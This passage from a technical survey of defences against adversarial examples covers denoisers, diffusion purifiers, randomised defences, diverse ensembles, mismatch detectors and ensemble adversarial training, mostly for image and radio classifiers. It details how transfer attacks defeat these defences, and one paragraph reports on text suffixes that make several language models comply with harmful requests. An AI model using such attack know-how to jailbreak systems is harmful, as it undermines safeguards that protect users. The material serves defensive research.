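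The high accuracies partly reflect a weak attack. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker could erase the digit by turning every pixel the same shade of grey. Accuracy still averages over 95% across this range, so the noise must have a very predictable pattern.

### Pooling attacks and architectures

An owner who doesn't know which surrogate the attacker will use can train the denoiser on noise from several. Mahfuz, Sahay and El Gamal (2020) give a simple algorithm for this in *Ensemble Noise Simulation to Handle Uncertainty about Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*. The owner chooses some attack methods and some networks, and attacks the whole training set with every combination of the two. The owner then shuffles the attacked images together with the clean ones and trains one autoencoder to return the clean original for each. With three attacks and two networks, the 60,000 training images of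 MNIST would yield 360,000 attacked ones.

The three attacks were Carlini-Wagner, the one-step fast gradient attack in the l2 norm, and DeepFool. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear near the input, takes the shortest step to the nearest boundary, and repeats this until the classifier makes a mistake.

On MNIST, the target was either a fully connected network or a small convolutional one, and the attacker had a somewhat larger network of either type. For each attack, Mahfuz and colleagues compared denoisers trained on one type of network with a denoiser trained on both. Then, using only fully connected networks, they compared denoisers trained on one or two attacks with a denoiser trained on all three.

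On CIFAR-10 they varied only the attack, because fully connected networks do badly on that dataset. The target had eight convolutional layers. To make the training noise more varied, they also attacked three versions of the target with a ninth layer added at different points. The attacker's surrogate had its ninth layer at a fourth point, so its architecture was not among those used to produce the training noise, but it was very similar to them.

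They reported the results in an unusual way. Let p be the number of percentage points by which the pooled denoiser raises accuracy, and t the average rise from the denoisers they compared it with. Their measure is

100 · (p − t) / |t|

When t is close to zero, a trivial difference can produce a very large percentage. Suppose an attack leaves the classifier at 95% accuracy, ordinary denoisers raise this to 96%, and the pooled one raises it to 97%. The measure gives an increase of 100%, though the pooled denoiser is only one point better. If the attack instead leaves accuracy at 10%, and ordinary denoisers raise it to 60% and the pooled one to 80%, the measure gives an increase of only 40% for a 20-point advantage. The paper's charts list the accuracy before cleaning and the value of t, so readers can convert the percentages back into points.

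The measure is even harder to read when there is no attack, because cleaning then usually lowers accuracy and both p and t are negative. Pooling the three attacks gave a score of +43.86% on unaltered MNIST digits, which means that the pooled denoiser lowered accuracy by 0.56 points for every point lost with ordinary denoisers. On CIFAR-10 the score was −10.12%, which means a slightly larger loss than with ordinary denoisers.

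Pooling helped in most cases, and pooling architecture types made a bigger difference than pooling attacks. Mahfuz and colleagues attribute this to having tuned all three attacks to be about equally visible. Another possible reason is that different attacks on one network all follow that network's gradient, while a fully connected and a convolutional network have different gradients. But the finding about architecture types comes only from MNIST.

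The comparison also favours the pooled denoiser. Its training data always included the attacker's type of network and method of attack, and the denoisers used for comparison were chosen because theirs did not. The results therefore show what an owner loses by leaving something out of the pool, but little about how the pooled denoiser handles noise from outside the pool. *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders* (2019) comes closer to testing this, with autoencoders trained against white-box attacks on MNIST. An autoencoder trained with several convolutional classifiers protected classifiers absent from its training much better than one trained with a single classifier, even when their architectures were very different from those used in training.

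Cleaning the input lowered accuracy when the attack was weak. One attack on MNIST left the undefended classifier at 98.2% accuracy, and every denoiser reduced it. The same happened with DeepFool on CIFAR-10. DeepFool stops as soon as it has fooled the surrogate, so its examples seldom transfer, and the denoiser has little to correct. Mahfuz and colleagues suggest measuring the strength of an attack first and skipping the denoiser if the attack is weak. That would require a detector, which an informed attacker could also try to fool. The attacker was unaware of the defence in all of these experiments.

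### The guided denoiser and the NIPS 2017 competition

A denoiser can remove most of the noise from a photograph and still fail to protect the classifier. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, trained a denoiser on ImageNet to match the pixels of the clean image. Under attacks with a budget of 16/255, it reduced the average difference between the attacked and clean images from 0.044 to 0.016, but accuracy was 13.8%, compared with 14.4% without the denoiser. The remaining noise grew through the classifier's layers, and near the output it was almost as large as it was without denoising.

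They therefore changed the training goal. The guided denoiser compares what happens near the top of the classifier when it receives the cleaned image and when it receives the original:

L = ‖f_l(D(x̃)) − f_l(x)‖₁

Here f_l is the output of a layer l near the end of the classifier. When l was the layer of raw class scores, accuracy under the same attacks rose to 69.2%, and accuracy on unaltered photographs fell only from 76.7% to 76.2%. The cleaned images differed more from the originals than the attacked ones did. The denoiser removed some of the noise, but it also added a perturbation that pushed the classifier back towards the right answer.

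Liao and colleagues also trained their denoiser on pooled noise, which came from seven combinations of attacks and networks on 30,000 photographs. They tested it on attacks made with Inception-v4, which they had kept out of the pool. At 16/255 the classifier was 72.2% accurate with the denoiser and 41.0% without it. They did not see the large drop in accuracy that Sahay and colleagues had measured with an unfamiliar surrogate, though the pool did contain Inception-v3, a closely related network.

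The method faced a harder test in a competition at the 2017 NIPS machine learning conference, described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018). Teams submitted attacks and defences as programs, and the organisers ran them against each other on 5,000 unpublished photographs with budgets from 4/255 to 16/255. Attackers could not query the defences, and defenders did not know which attacks they would face. The final round had 107 defences, 91 untargeted attacks and 65 targeted ones.

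The guided denoiser came first, with an average accuracy of 95.3%. The entry combined four classifiers, each with its own denoiser. Two of the classifiers were also adversarially trained, so the accuracy was not due to the denoisers alone. The same team won both attack tracks with the momentum method.

The average hides a large weakness in the winner, whose accuracy fell to 11.8% under one of the submitted attacks. The defence with the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, finished 24th with an average of 87.2%. Which figure matters depends on the attacker, since one who picks an attack at random will usually do badly against the winner, but one who can find the best attack will usually succeed. Attackers also had some knowledge of the defences. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) notes that its model, one of the official baseline defences, became public after the first round, which allowed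 white-box attacks on it.

Transfer attacks soon improved. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) rebuilt three of the top defences, including the winner, and attacked them along with three of the official baselines. The paper's method succeeded 73.0% of the time on average, compared with 66.4% for the competition's winning attack.

An attacker who knew about the guided denoiser could defeat it. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, ran ordinary PGD through the denoiser and the classifier together. With a budget of only 4/255, accuracy fell to 0%, and every targeted attack produced the chosen label. Liao and colleagues had described some of their tests as white-box, but conceded in a footnote that the attacker did not know about the denoiser. Athalye and Carlini consider security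 against such an attacker useless in practice, since any serious attacker would assume there might be a defence.

### Keeping the attacker guessing

If a denoiser fails once the attacker knows about it, the owner can try to hide which defence is running. In *Mitigating Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks via Denoising and Compression*, Mahfuz, Sahay and El Gamal (2021) gave the attacker the weights of five systems but did not reveal which one the owner would use. One had no defence, one used a denoiser, one used a compressing autoencoder, one used the denoiser followed by compression, and one sent the output of the denoiser's encoder straight to a classifier trained for that output. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 under Carlini-Wagner attacks.

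| Attack prepared for | No defence | Denoiser | Compression | Denoiser and compression | Encoder only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (No attack) | 90.4 | 88.6 | 84.7 | 84.7 | 83.3 |
| No defence | 6.3 | 87.8 | 84.3 | 84.3 | 82.8 |
| Denoiser | 89.8 | 7.4 | 83.8 | 83.0 | 80.6 |
| Compression | 90.0 | 88.0 | 8.9 | 83.6 | 81.7 |

Attacks did severe damage when the attacker guessed the defence correctly, but almost none otherwise. Mahfuz and colleagues concluded that the attacker's uncertainty protects the classifier, and advised owners to choose a defence at random for each input and sometimes to use none.

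They call the effect "replacement-induced robustness", the percentage of an attack's success that disappears when the owner switches to another defence. The attack on the denoiser lowered accuracy by 81.2 points with the denoiser in use and by 0.6 points with no defence, so the switch removed 99% of its success. The main version of the measure assumes the best available switch, which an owner can make only by knowing what the attacker has prepared for. An owner who chooses among the five at random would average 68.9% accuracy against this attack. If the attacker can submit ten pictures, there is an 89% chance that that owner uses the denoiser for at least one of them.

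Some MNIST results are less favourable to the argument, because defences that shared parts often failed together. A PGD attack prepared against a system that runs the denoiser and then compression lowered the accuracy of the encoder-only system, which uses the same trained encoder, from 96.6% to 45.5%.

The results also depend on the choice of attack. Carlini-Wagner without a confidence margin, as used here, and DeepFool are both minimum-distance attacks. Their examples transfer poorly because they stop just past the decision boundary. An attacker who expects to be unsure of the target model would push its examples further past the boundary.

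Mahfuz and colleagues also found that attacks on several defences at once were weaker, but this depended heavily on the attack method. On Fashion-MNIST, average accuracy was 79.8% after a Carlini-Wagner attack on all five systems and 28.0% after the DeepFool version. Carlini-Wagner is normally the stronger attack, so the 79.8% figure probably reflects poor tuning. The paper still bases its advice on which defences to train first on the Carlini-Wagner results.

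A better attack had already beaten a similar defence. *MagNet* (2017) combines detectors with autoencoders that clean the input, and the owner picks one of several at random. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, assumed an attacker who has the classifier and knows the scheme but not the trained autoencoders. They trained 32 autoencoders and searched for changes that fooled the classifier, with a confidence margin, whichever of the 32 cleaned the input. The targeted attacks succeeded against the real system 99% of the time on MNIST and every time on CIFAR-10. The average l2 change grew from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10.

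MagNet's autoencoders resemble one another, so its failure doesn't show what happens when the owner mixes different kinds of defence. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* switches autoencoders on and off at three places in a network. Attacks prepared against the network with all three switched on transferred only partly to the other arrangements, which supports the case for keeping the attacker uncertain about which arrangement is in use.

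### One attack against eight purifiers

The experiments on purifiers (cleaning steps) in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (July 2026) are the strongest evidence against relying on uncertainty. Five of the eight purifiers tested use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. A typical diffusion purifier adds random noise to the input to mask the attacker's perturbation, then uses the model to remove both. The other three purifiers are a mean filter, a Gaussian filter with added noise, and JPEG compression.

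The attacker did not prepare for any of the eight. The surrogate combined the classifier with a fast diffusion purifier, DDIM, that takes three denoising steps. The attack was ordinary PGD with 40 steps and a budget of 4/255. Because the purifier is random, the attack averaged the gradient over five runs at every step. The table gives success rates in per cent for this attack, for PGD on the bare classifier, and for the same attack computed through the Gaussian filter.

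| Purifier in use | Unaware of any purifier | Through DDIM | Through the Gaussian filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 31.4 | 94.2 | 99.8 |
| Gaussian filter | 32.8 | 96.2 | 100.0 |
| JPEG | 19.4 | 82.2 | 39.4 |
| DiffPure | 6.0 | 63.6 | 7.8 |
| MimicDiffusion | 24.8 | 80.8 | 54.8 |
| ContrastDiff | 5.0 | 58.0 | 7.8 |
| DCDefense | 6.0 | 69.6 | 10.6 |
| SSNI | 6.2 | 91.2 | 16.2 |

In the first column of results, where the classifiers are mismatched, the purifiers look effective. Through DDIM, the average success rate was 80.4% including the bare classifier and 79.5% for the eight purifiers alone. The average including the bare classifier rose to 98.8% at 8/255 and 100% at 16/255.

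If the owner picked one of the eight purifiers at random for each image, the attacker's uncertainty about which one was running would add no protection. The attacker would still succeed 79.5% of the time on average with a single version of each image. The paper did not test a randomised system, but this follows from its results for each purifier separately.

The last column shows why Mahfuz and colleagues could reach the opposite conclusion. An attack prepared for a weak purifier fails against most of the stronger ones, much as their wrongly aimed attacks did, but an attack that gets through a strong purifier tends to get through weaker ones and other strong ones. The paper attributes this to purifiers leaving similar parts of an image open to attack. Random noise was added to images to map where each purifier's output remained sensitive, and the maps were positively correlated for every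 pair of purifiers.

All of these systems used the same ordinary ResNet-50 after the purifier, and the attacker had its exact weights. The paper argues that this did not make transfer inevitable, because attacks through the Gaussian filter had the same advantage and still failed against most diffusion purifiers. That shows the choice of surrogate purifier matters, but the attack may still have depended on knowing the classifier, and it was not tested against a classifier with a different architecture. Without purifiers, PGD examples made on this ResNet-50 rarely fooled other ordinary networks at 4/255, so an owner who keeps both the purifier and the classifier private may be much safer than the table suggests.

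## Combining unlike models

An owner can also run several classifiers, called an ensemble, on every input and combine their answers. An ensemble helps only if a perturbation that fools one member does not fool most of the others.

Suppose three networks classify each picture by majority vote, and an attack fools each of them 30% of the time. If they all fail on the same pictures, the ensemble also fails 30% of the time, no less often than a single network. If they fail independently, the ensemble fails 21.6% of the time. If no perturbation fools two of them, the ensemble never fails. Independence stops helping once the attack is strong. If the attack fools each network 60% of the time, independently, it fools the majority 64.8% of the time.

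Many ensembles average their members' probabilities instead of counting votes, so one very confident member can outweigh the others. With two classes, if two members give the right class 60% and the third gives it 0%, the average is 40% and the ensemble is wrong.

Networks that differ only in their random starting weights tend to be fooled by the same adversarial examples, because they learn many of the same fragile features. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) measured this on CIFAR-10 with ensembles of ResNet-20, a small convolutional network. The attacker trained separate ensembles of the same network as surrogates and made 30 adversarial versions of each image. An image counted as correct only if the target classified all 30 correctly. At an l-infinity budget of 0.01, an ordinary ensemble of three networks kept 9.6% accuracy and one of eight kept 9.7%. At 0.03, or about 8/255,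 both fell to 0%. The test is strict, but the five extra networks should have helped somewhat if they had different weaknesses.

Varying the models' architecture helps more than varying only their starting weights, training data and settings. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, count how many perturbations of an image an attacker needs to fool a given share of models, where a model is fooled if it misclassifies at least one of them. They compared three pools of MNIST classifiers. The first varied only the starting weights, the second also varied the training data and settings, and the third mixed fully connected and convolutional networks. The mixed pool required the most perturbations. Some of its advantage may come from the convolutional networks, which are individually harder to fool on MNIST,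 because the measure gives its highest score when no set of attacks fools the required share of models.

An ensemble gives only limited protection, even when its members have unrelated weaknesses. If the loss gradients of N members are equal in length and at right angles to one another, a step along their sum has a cosine of 1/√N with each gradient. To a first approximation, fooling all the members then takes √N times the l2 perturbation needed to fool one, or 1.7 times for three members and 2.8 times for eight. But the attacker has to know all the gradients to find this direction. A surrogate that resembles only one member gives a direction that hardly affects the rest.

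### Radio signals in two forms

*A Deep Ensemble-based Wireless Receiver Architecture for Mitigating Adversarial Attacks* (Sahay, Brinton and Love, 2021) presents an ensemble designed specifically to defend against attackers who lack access to the target model. Its classifiers identify a radio signal's modulation, the way the sender encoded data in the wave. The attacker transmits a weak interfering signal to make the receiver choose the wrong modulation type. The main dataset has 24,000 signals of four types, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. A second dataset has 16,384 signals.

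Each signal is a series r of 128 complex numbers. A network can receive these measurements directly, in the time domain, or in the frequency domain, after a Fourier transform:

R[p] = Σₖ r[k] · e^(−2πjpk/128)

The indices k and p run from 0 to 127, and j is the square root of −1. The transform is reversible and keeps the perturbation the same size relative to the signal. Unlike PCA or a denoiser, it removes none of the perturbation. Any protection comes from networks learning to use the two forms differently.

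Sahay and colleagues measured the attack by the power of its perturbation relative to the background noise, in decibels. In most tests the signal was 18 decibels stronger than the noise, so a perturbation at 8 decibels had about six times the power of the noise and a tenth that of the signal. They considered perturbations imperceptible up to 1 decibel.

They first tested an attacker who knew that the receiver used the time domain and had one of four networks, but not which one. The network could be fully connected, convolutional, recurrent (which reads the measurements in order and keeps a memory of earlier ones), or a combination of convolutional and recurrent layers. Attacks always did less damage to the other architectures than to the one used to make them. The combined network lost almost no accuracy to imperceptible iterated attacks made on the other three.

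In the next test, the attacker knew the architecture but had trained it on the wrong form of the signal. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of the network under direct attack and of the same architecture trained on the other form.

| Dataset | Architecture | Attack | Attacked network | Other form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | Convolutional | One-step, time, 5 dB | 39.14 | 89.50 |
| Main | Combined | One-step, frequency, 5 dB | 31.03 | 94.25 |
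| Second | Convolutional | Iterated, frequency, 5 dB | 59.89 | 64.04 |
| Second | Combined | One-step, time, 10 dB | 25.87 | 40.36 |

Changing the form made a large difference on the main dataset, but the last two rows show a small one.

For an attacker who knows neither the architecture nor the form, Sahay and colleagues built an ensemble from the convolutional and combined architectures, which had resisted best in the earlier tests. They trained M = 4 networks on each form, adding 30 noisy copies of every training signal. If fᵢ(r) and gᵢ(R) are the class probabilities from the i-th network in each domain, the ensemble computes

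ŷ = (1/2M) · Σᵢ [fᵢ(r) + gᵢ(R)]

and chooses the class with the highest average.

The attacker's surrogate was VT-CNN2, a convolutional network widely used for this task. Under an iterated time-domain attack at 8 decibels on the main dataset, the mixed ensemble raised accuracy from 22.23% to 90.53%. An ordinary ensemble, whose members shared one architecture and one form of input, reached 25.94%. A single network trained on noisy copies reached 47.86%, and one that classified an autoencoder's compressed version of the signal reached 65.33%. On the second dataset, the mixed ensemble did only about as well as the autoencoder method.

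The starting figure of 22.23% appears to be the accuracy of VT-CNN2, the model used to make the attacks, which makes it a white-box result. Almost any other network would have done better. The ordinary ensemble also seems to have closely resembled VT-CNN2, because their accuracies under the stronger-margin Carlini-Wagner attacks were within about 1.3 points of each other. The experiment therefore shows that differing from the attacker's model helps, but not how much of the benefit requires eight networks. A fairer comparison would have included a single member of the ensemble.

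The Carlini-Wagner results need care as well. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three settings of the confidence parameter κ.

| κ | VT-CNN2, time | Ensemble, time | VT-CNN2, frequency | Ensemble, frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.53 | 99.67 | 11.94 | 99.58 |
| 20 | 60.47 | 94.81 | 15.67 | 98.72 |
| 50 | 94.13 | 99.25 | 18.44 | 98.19 |

A higher κ should make an adversarial example more likely to transfer, but in the time domain it made the attack fail on the surrogate, VT-CNN2, probably because the search seldom found a perturbation with the required margin. At κ = 50, VT-CNN2 classified 94.13% of the attacked signals correctly, so the ensemble's 99.25% accuracy is hardly evidence of a defence. The frequency-domain results are better evidence, since those attacks still succeeded against the surrogate.

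Sahay and colleagues attacked the final ensemble with only one surrogate, VT-CNN2. They expected similar results with other surrogates, including the ensemble's own members, but did not test this. They also did not test an attacker who imitates the ensemble. Someone who had heard of the design could train both architectures on both forms of the input. Because the Fourier transform is linear, they could then easily compute a single gradient through all the models.

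### Training members to have different weaknesses

Instead of hoping that different networks will have different weaknesses, an owner can train for it. DVERGE, the method from Yang and colleagues, does this with networks of the same architecture. It starts with two training images, for example a cat x and a dog xₛ. It then alters the dog slightly until a chosen layer l of member j responds to it much as it responds to the cat:

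x′ⱼ = argmin_z ‖fⱼˡ(z) − fⱼˡ(x)‖₂², subject to ‖z − xₛ‖∞ ≤ ε

The altered picture still looks like a dog but contains the fragile features that member j associates with the cat. DVERGE trains every other member i to label it correctly as a dog, yₛ, by minimising the average of

Σ_{j≠i} J(x′ⱼ, yₛ, θᵢ)

where θᵢ is the weights of member i. The members take turns, and the layer changes at random from one pass through the data to the next. In ordinary adversarial training, a network learns to resist attacks on itself and has to give up fragile features. Here it learns to resist attacks on its colleagues, so it can keep fragile features that they do not use. This costs less accuracy on unaltered images.

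In an ensemble of three models, only 3% to 6% of the adversarial examples that fooled one member also fooled another. With ADP, an earlier method that makes members disagree about the less likely classes, the figure was 60% to 70%. With GAL, which penalises gradient alignment, more than 80% of attacks still transferred between two of the three members.

The next table gives accuracy in per cent for ensembles of eight models at a budget of 0.03. The defence-aware attacker trained separate ensembles with the same defence.

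| Training method | No attack | Ordinary surrogates | Defence-aware surrogates | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4 | 0 | – | 0 |
| GAL | 92.4 | 21.7 | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| DVERGE | 91.1 | 65.0 | 32.0 | 10.7 |
| Adversarial training | 79.4 | 74.9 | – | 48.9 |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 85.0 | 76.8 | – | 40.8 |

DVERGE lost about half its accuracy under transferred attacks when the attacker knew the method, even without the trained weights. The white-box result shows that a perturbation can fool the ensemble as a whole even when transfer between members is low. Adding adversarial training gave much better protection but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by six points. DVERGE took almost as long to train as adversarial training, at 10.5 hours for three members compared with 11.5, while an ordinary ensemble took one hour.

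*TRS* (2021) explains why penalising gradient alignment alone, as GAL does, is not enough. Two models can have perpendicular gradients at an image while their decision boundaries lie close together a short distance away. Alignment at one point indicates alignment nearby only if the gradients change slowly.

The paper proves an upper bound on the probability that a targeted attack fools two models at once. Let c be the highest cosine between their loss gradients, G the largest size of either gradient, and β the fastest rate at which either gradient can change with distance. If ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the models' average losses on ordinary data and L is the lowest loss either model assigns to the attacker's chosen class, the probability is at most

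(ξ₁ + ξ₂) / (L − εG · (1 + √((1 + c)/2)) − βε²)

This holds when ε is small enough to keep the denominator positive. If the gradients go from pointing in the same direction to being perpendicular, c falls from 1 to 0, but the factor in brackets falls only from 2 to 1.71. Halving G halves the whole middle term, so shrinking the gradients can matter more than making them less aligned.

TRS therefore adds two penalties to the ordinary training loss for each pair of members:

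λₐ · |cos(∇J₁, ∇J₂)| + λ_b · max (‖∇J₁(x̂)‖₂ + ‖∇J₂(x̂)‖₂)

The maximum is over points x̂ near the training image, and the weights λₐ and λ_b balance the two aims. The first penalty uses the absolute value because opposite gradients would make the members' predictions conflict.

In white-box tests on CIFAR-10 using 50-step PGD with a budget of 0.01, TRS kept 50.5% accuracy and DVERGE kept 37.1%. A version of TRS with only the alignment penalty kept 0%. Under attacks transferred from ordinary ensembles with a budget of 0.06, TRS kept over 25%, while every other ensemble in the comparison fell below 6%. Yang and colleagues had measured 22.5% for an eight-member DVERGE ensemble at that budget, so ensemble size may explain part of the gap, although they used a different set of attacks.

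Smoothing can also make an ensemble less diverse. *LOTOS* (2024) found that limiting how quickly each member's output can change made the members more robust individually but also more alike, so attacks transferred between them more often. To counter this, it makes corresponding layers of different members respond most strongly to perpendicular directions. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that this method reduces transfer within an ensemble and can be combined with other diversity methods.

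### Disagreement as a warning

An owner can also leave the classifiers vulnerable and treat disagreement between them as a sign of an attack. In *Generalizable Adversarial Examples Detection Based on Bi-model Decision Mismatch*, Monteiro, Albuquerque and colleagues (2018) paired a convolutional network with a fully connected one for MNIST, and VGG16 with ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10. For each image, they joined the two networks' class probabilities into a list of 20 numbers, then trained an SVM on these lists to tell attacked images from clean ones.

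The detector was right 91% to 93% of the time on four gradient-based attacks. It usually recognised kinds of attack it had not been trained on, though a detector trained only on blurred digits was right 54% of the time against DeepFool, little better than guessing.

The attacks made disagreement between the two networks likely, because each was computed on only one network and was just strong enough to fool it, and such examples rarely transfer to another. An attacker who pushed both networks towards the same wrong class would remove the disagreement the detector relies on. Monteiro and colleagues left black-box and targeted attacks to future work.

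False alarms would be a problem too. About half of the test images were attacks. If only one upload in a hundred is an attack, and the detector catches 93% of attacks and wrongly flags 7% of clean images, only about one alarm in eight is real. Some false alarms are unavoidable because the two networks also disagree about difficult ordinary images.

### Attackers can combine models too

An attacker can use the same diversity to find perturbations that work on many models. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, computed targeted attacks on up to 64 image classifiers at once, with a budget of 8/255. For T surrogates, the success rate on other models followed

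success rate = a · log T + C

where a and C depend on the target and the chosen label. Each doubling of the number of surrogates therefore added about the same number of percentage points. Simply averaging the gradients stopped working with many surrogates because they cancelled out, so the attack used a method that favours directions the models share.

Using more surrogates also made attacks more successful against defences, even though the surrogates were all ordinary models. Success rose by more than 20% against adversarially trained networks, more than 30% against the purifier DiffPure and more than 70% against the guided denoiser. Liu and colleagues did not attack an ensemble trained for diversity, but their results suggest that using a single surrogate, as in the radio experiment, is a weak test.

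*Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) concludes that the best surrogates are strong and different from one another. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* recommends mixing ordinary and adversarially trained models before mixing architecture families. Removing the ordinary surrogates hardly affected attacks on adversarially trained targets, and removing the adversarially trained surrogates hardly affected attacks on ordinary targets. An owner who mixes only architectures may therefore miss the most important difference, which is how the models were trained.

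Attacks that use diverse surrogates do not always succeed. Wang and colleagues found that attacks made on several surrogates were consistently strong against convolutional networks but less predictable against transformers. Variants of a single network made poorer surrogates than separate networks, probably because they were too similar to one another. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) points out that the computation an attack needs depends on how many models it uses at each step, so an attacker can limit the computation by rotating through a large collection a few models at a time.

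### Newer ensembles

Recent work on defences supports combining models only when they differ in a useful way. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) tested three ways of combining classifiers that detect attacks in network traffic. Against transferred attacks, the ensembles' balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) averaged 0.87, lower than that of some individual models.

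Giving models different inputs seems more effective than varying only their weights. *AdROD* (2026), a defence for the object detectors in self-driving cars, uses one network to generate many detectors, each with its own transformation of the image. Adding the transformations lowered the attack success rate by an average of 26.3 percentage points compared with varying only the weights, but it also somewhat reduced accuracy on ordinary images. This agrees with the radio results, where using the two forms of input often made attacks transfer less between networks of the same architecture.

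How an ensemble combines its members' outputs can also matter. *CEAR* (2026) trains diverse members and certifies some answers, proving that no perturbation below a certain size can change them. A geometric median of the members' outputs, which limits the influence of an outlier, certified more answers when the members were confident and the perturbations were small. Fixed weights worked better for larger perturbations and less confident members.

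"Ensemble everything everywhere", a 2024 defence, combines several resolutions of an image with predictions from several layers of a network. It did well against AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, but *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) built a stronger attack tailored to it and concluded that it is not highly robust in the worst case. That attacker knew the defence, so the result does not show how well the defence resists adversarial examples made on a different model.

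Models from different suppliers may also be more alike than they look. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained 20 varied MNIST networks on 240,000 digits labelled by one teacher network. An attacker then needed substantially fewer perturbations to fool 85% of the networks, although each network was about as hard to fool individually as before.

They found a similar pattern in language models, where the attack was a string of text added to a harmful request. Making all eight models, from five developers, comply with a request took an average of 5.4 different strings. The average fell to 4.1 after fine-tuning on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, and to 3.8 after further fine-tuning on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6. Fine-tuning also made individual models easier to attack, but in a pool of ten small models this explained only part of the drop, since individual robustness fell by 5.3% while the number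 of strings needed to compromise 85% of the pool fell by 15.0%.

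## Training on attacks made with other models

A classifier's owner can make adversarial examples on other models and train the classifier to label them correctly. The classifier then learns from the kind of input that an attacker with a surrogate model would send. The owner needs the other models only during training, whereas an ensemble runs several classifiers on every input.

In ordinary adversarial training, the owner attacks the model being trained. For each training image x with correct class y, the owner looks for the change δ within the budget that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights θ to lower that loss:

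min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} J(x + δ, y, θ) ]

E stands for the average over the training data. Every update changes the weights θ, so the owner has to compute a new attack each time. An attack made on a fixed outside model doesn't depend on θ, so the owner can prepare it in advance.

### Ordinary adversarial training against transferred attacks

Adversarial training is meant to stop white-box attacks, but it works even better against attacks transferred from an ordinary surrogate. Djilani and colleagues compared two ResNet-50s on ImageNet, one of them adversarially trained, with perturbations of up to 4/255. The strongest transferred attack was LGV, which keeps training the surrogate at a high learning rate and attacks the versions this produces. It succeeded 90.1% of the time on the ordinary network and 2.9% on the robust one. White-box attacks fooled the robust network 43.8% of the time, and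 the query-based Square Attack fooled it 16.1% of the time. Against four newer robust networks, no attack transferred from an ordinary surrogate succeeded much more than 1% of the time.

Several transferred attacks fooled one of the strongest defences against white-box attacks more often than they fooled networks with simple adversarial training. The defence combined a robust network with an ordinary one, and Djilani and colleagues suspect that it was more vulnerable because the ordinary network resembled the attackers' surrogates.

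*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* covers nine attacks and 181 models. As in the tests described earlier, attacks computed on robust surrogates worked better against robust targets. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, robust targets misclassified 12.3% of images without an attack. One of the best attacks raised this to 15.7% when computed on ordinary surrogates and to 29.5% when computed on a robust one. Among robust surrogates, the degree of robustness made little difference.

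The paper then treats the choice of model as a game. The table gives the average error rate (%) of ImageNet targets under the same attack at 4/255.

| Surrogate | Ordinary target | Robust target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.2 | 30.0 |
| Robust | 34.8 | 36.4 |

An attacker who knows which kind of target the owner uses will choose a surrogate of the same kind. The owner then does best with a robust model, which has an error rate of 36.4%. If the attacker doesn't know, the owner can do slightly better by choosing at random, with a 21.5% chance of using an ordinary model. This gives an error rate of 36.1% whichever surrogate the attacker picks. If the attacker also chooses at random in the right proportions, the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone.

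The paper concludes that openness about defences can harm security. The harm is very small in this game, at 0.3 percentage points, and was at most 1.0 points for any attack on either dataset. An attacker who expects a sensible owner to use a robust model will usually guess the defence correctly without being told.

### Masked gradients

Adversarial training is slow because a strong attack takes several steps and the owner has to repeat it throughout training. Early attempts on ImageNet saved time by using a one-step attack. Kurakin and others trained the convolutional network Inception-v3 with a one-step attack that moves each image towards the class the network considers least likely. At a budget of 16/256, an ordinary Inception-v3 had an error rate of 69.6% under this attack. The adversarially trained version had an error rate of 26.6%, not much above its 22.0% without any attack.

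*Ensemble Adversarial Training* showed that most of this protection was illusory. Examples made with the same attack on a different network, Inception-v4, raised the trained network's error rate to 36.3%, so an attacker without access to the target did better than one with full (white-box) access. Adding a small random step before computing the gradient raised the white-box error rate to 64.8%.

This happens because a network can lower its loss on one-step attacks without becoming robust. Its loss can bend sharply close to each training image, so that the gradient there points in an unhelpful direction and the attack produces an image the network still classifies correctly. This is the gradient masking described earlier, which adversarial training had produced by accident.

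Several measurements support this explanation. The average cosine between the perturbations from one-step and multi-step attacks was 0.13 in the ordinary Inception-v3 and 0.02 in the trained network, so a single step gave almost no information about the trained network's real weaknesses. The trained network's gradients were also larger than the ordinary network's, so its loss had not simply become flat.

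### Ensemble adversarial training

One solution is to train on multi-step attacks, as Mądry and colleagues did, but this takes much more compute. Ensemble adversarial training uses one-step attacks but generates some of the examples on other networks with fixed weights. The network being trained cannot weaken those examples by distorting its own gradients. Despite the method's name, the owner deploys only one network.

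The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a few networks that have already finished training.
2. For each batch of training images, pick either one of these networks or the network being trained.
3. Attack half of the batch on the chosen network, and leave the other half unaltered.
4. Update the weights on the whole batch, using the correct labels.

The researchers kept three networks out of training and tested the result with attacks made on each network separately and on all three together. They used five attack methods, including PGD, for a total of 20 attacks. The table gives error rates in per cent, with the highest of the 20 in the last column.

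| Network | Training | No attack | White-box, one step | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
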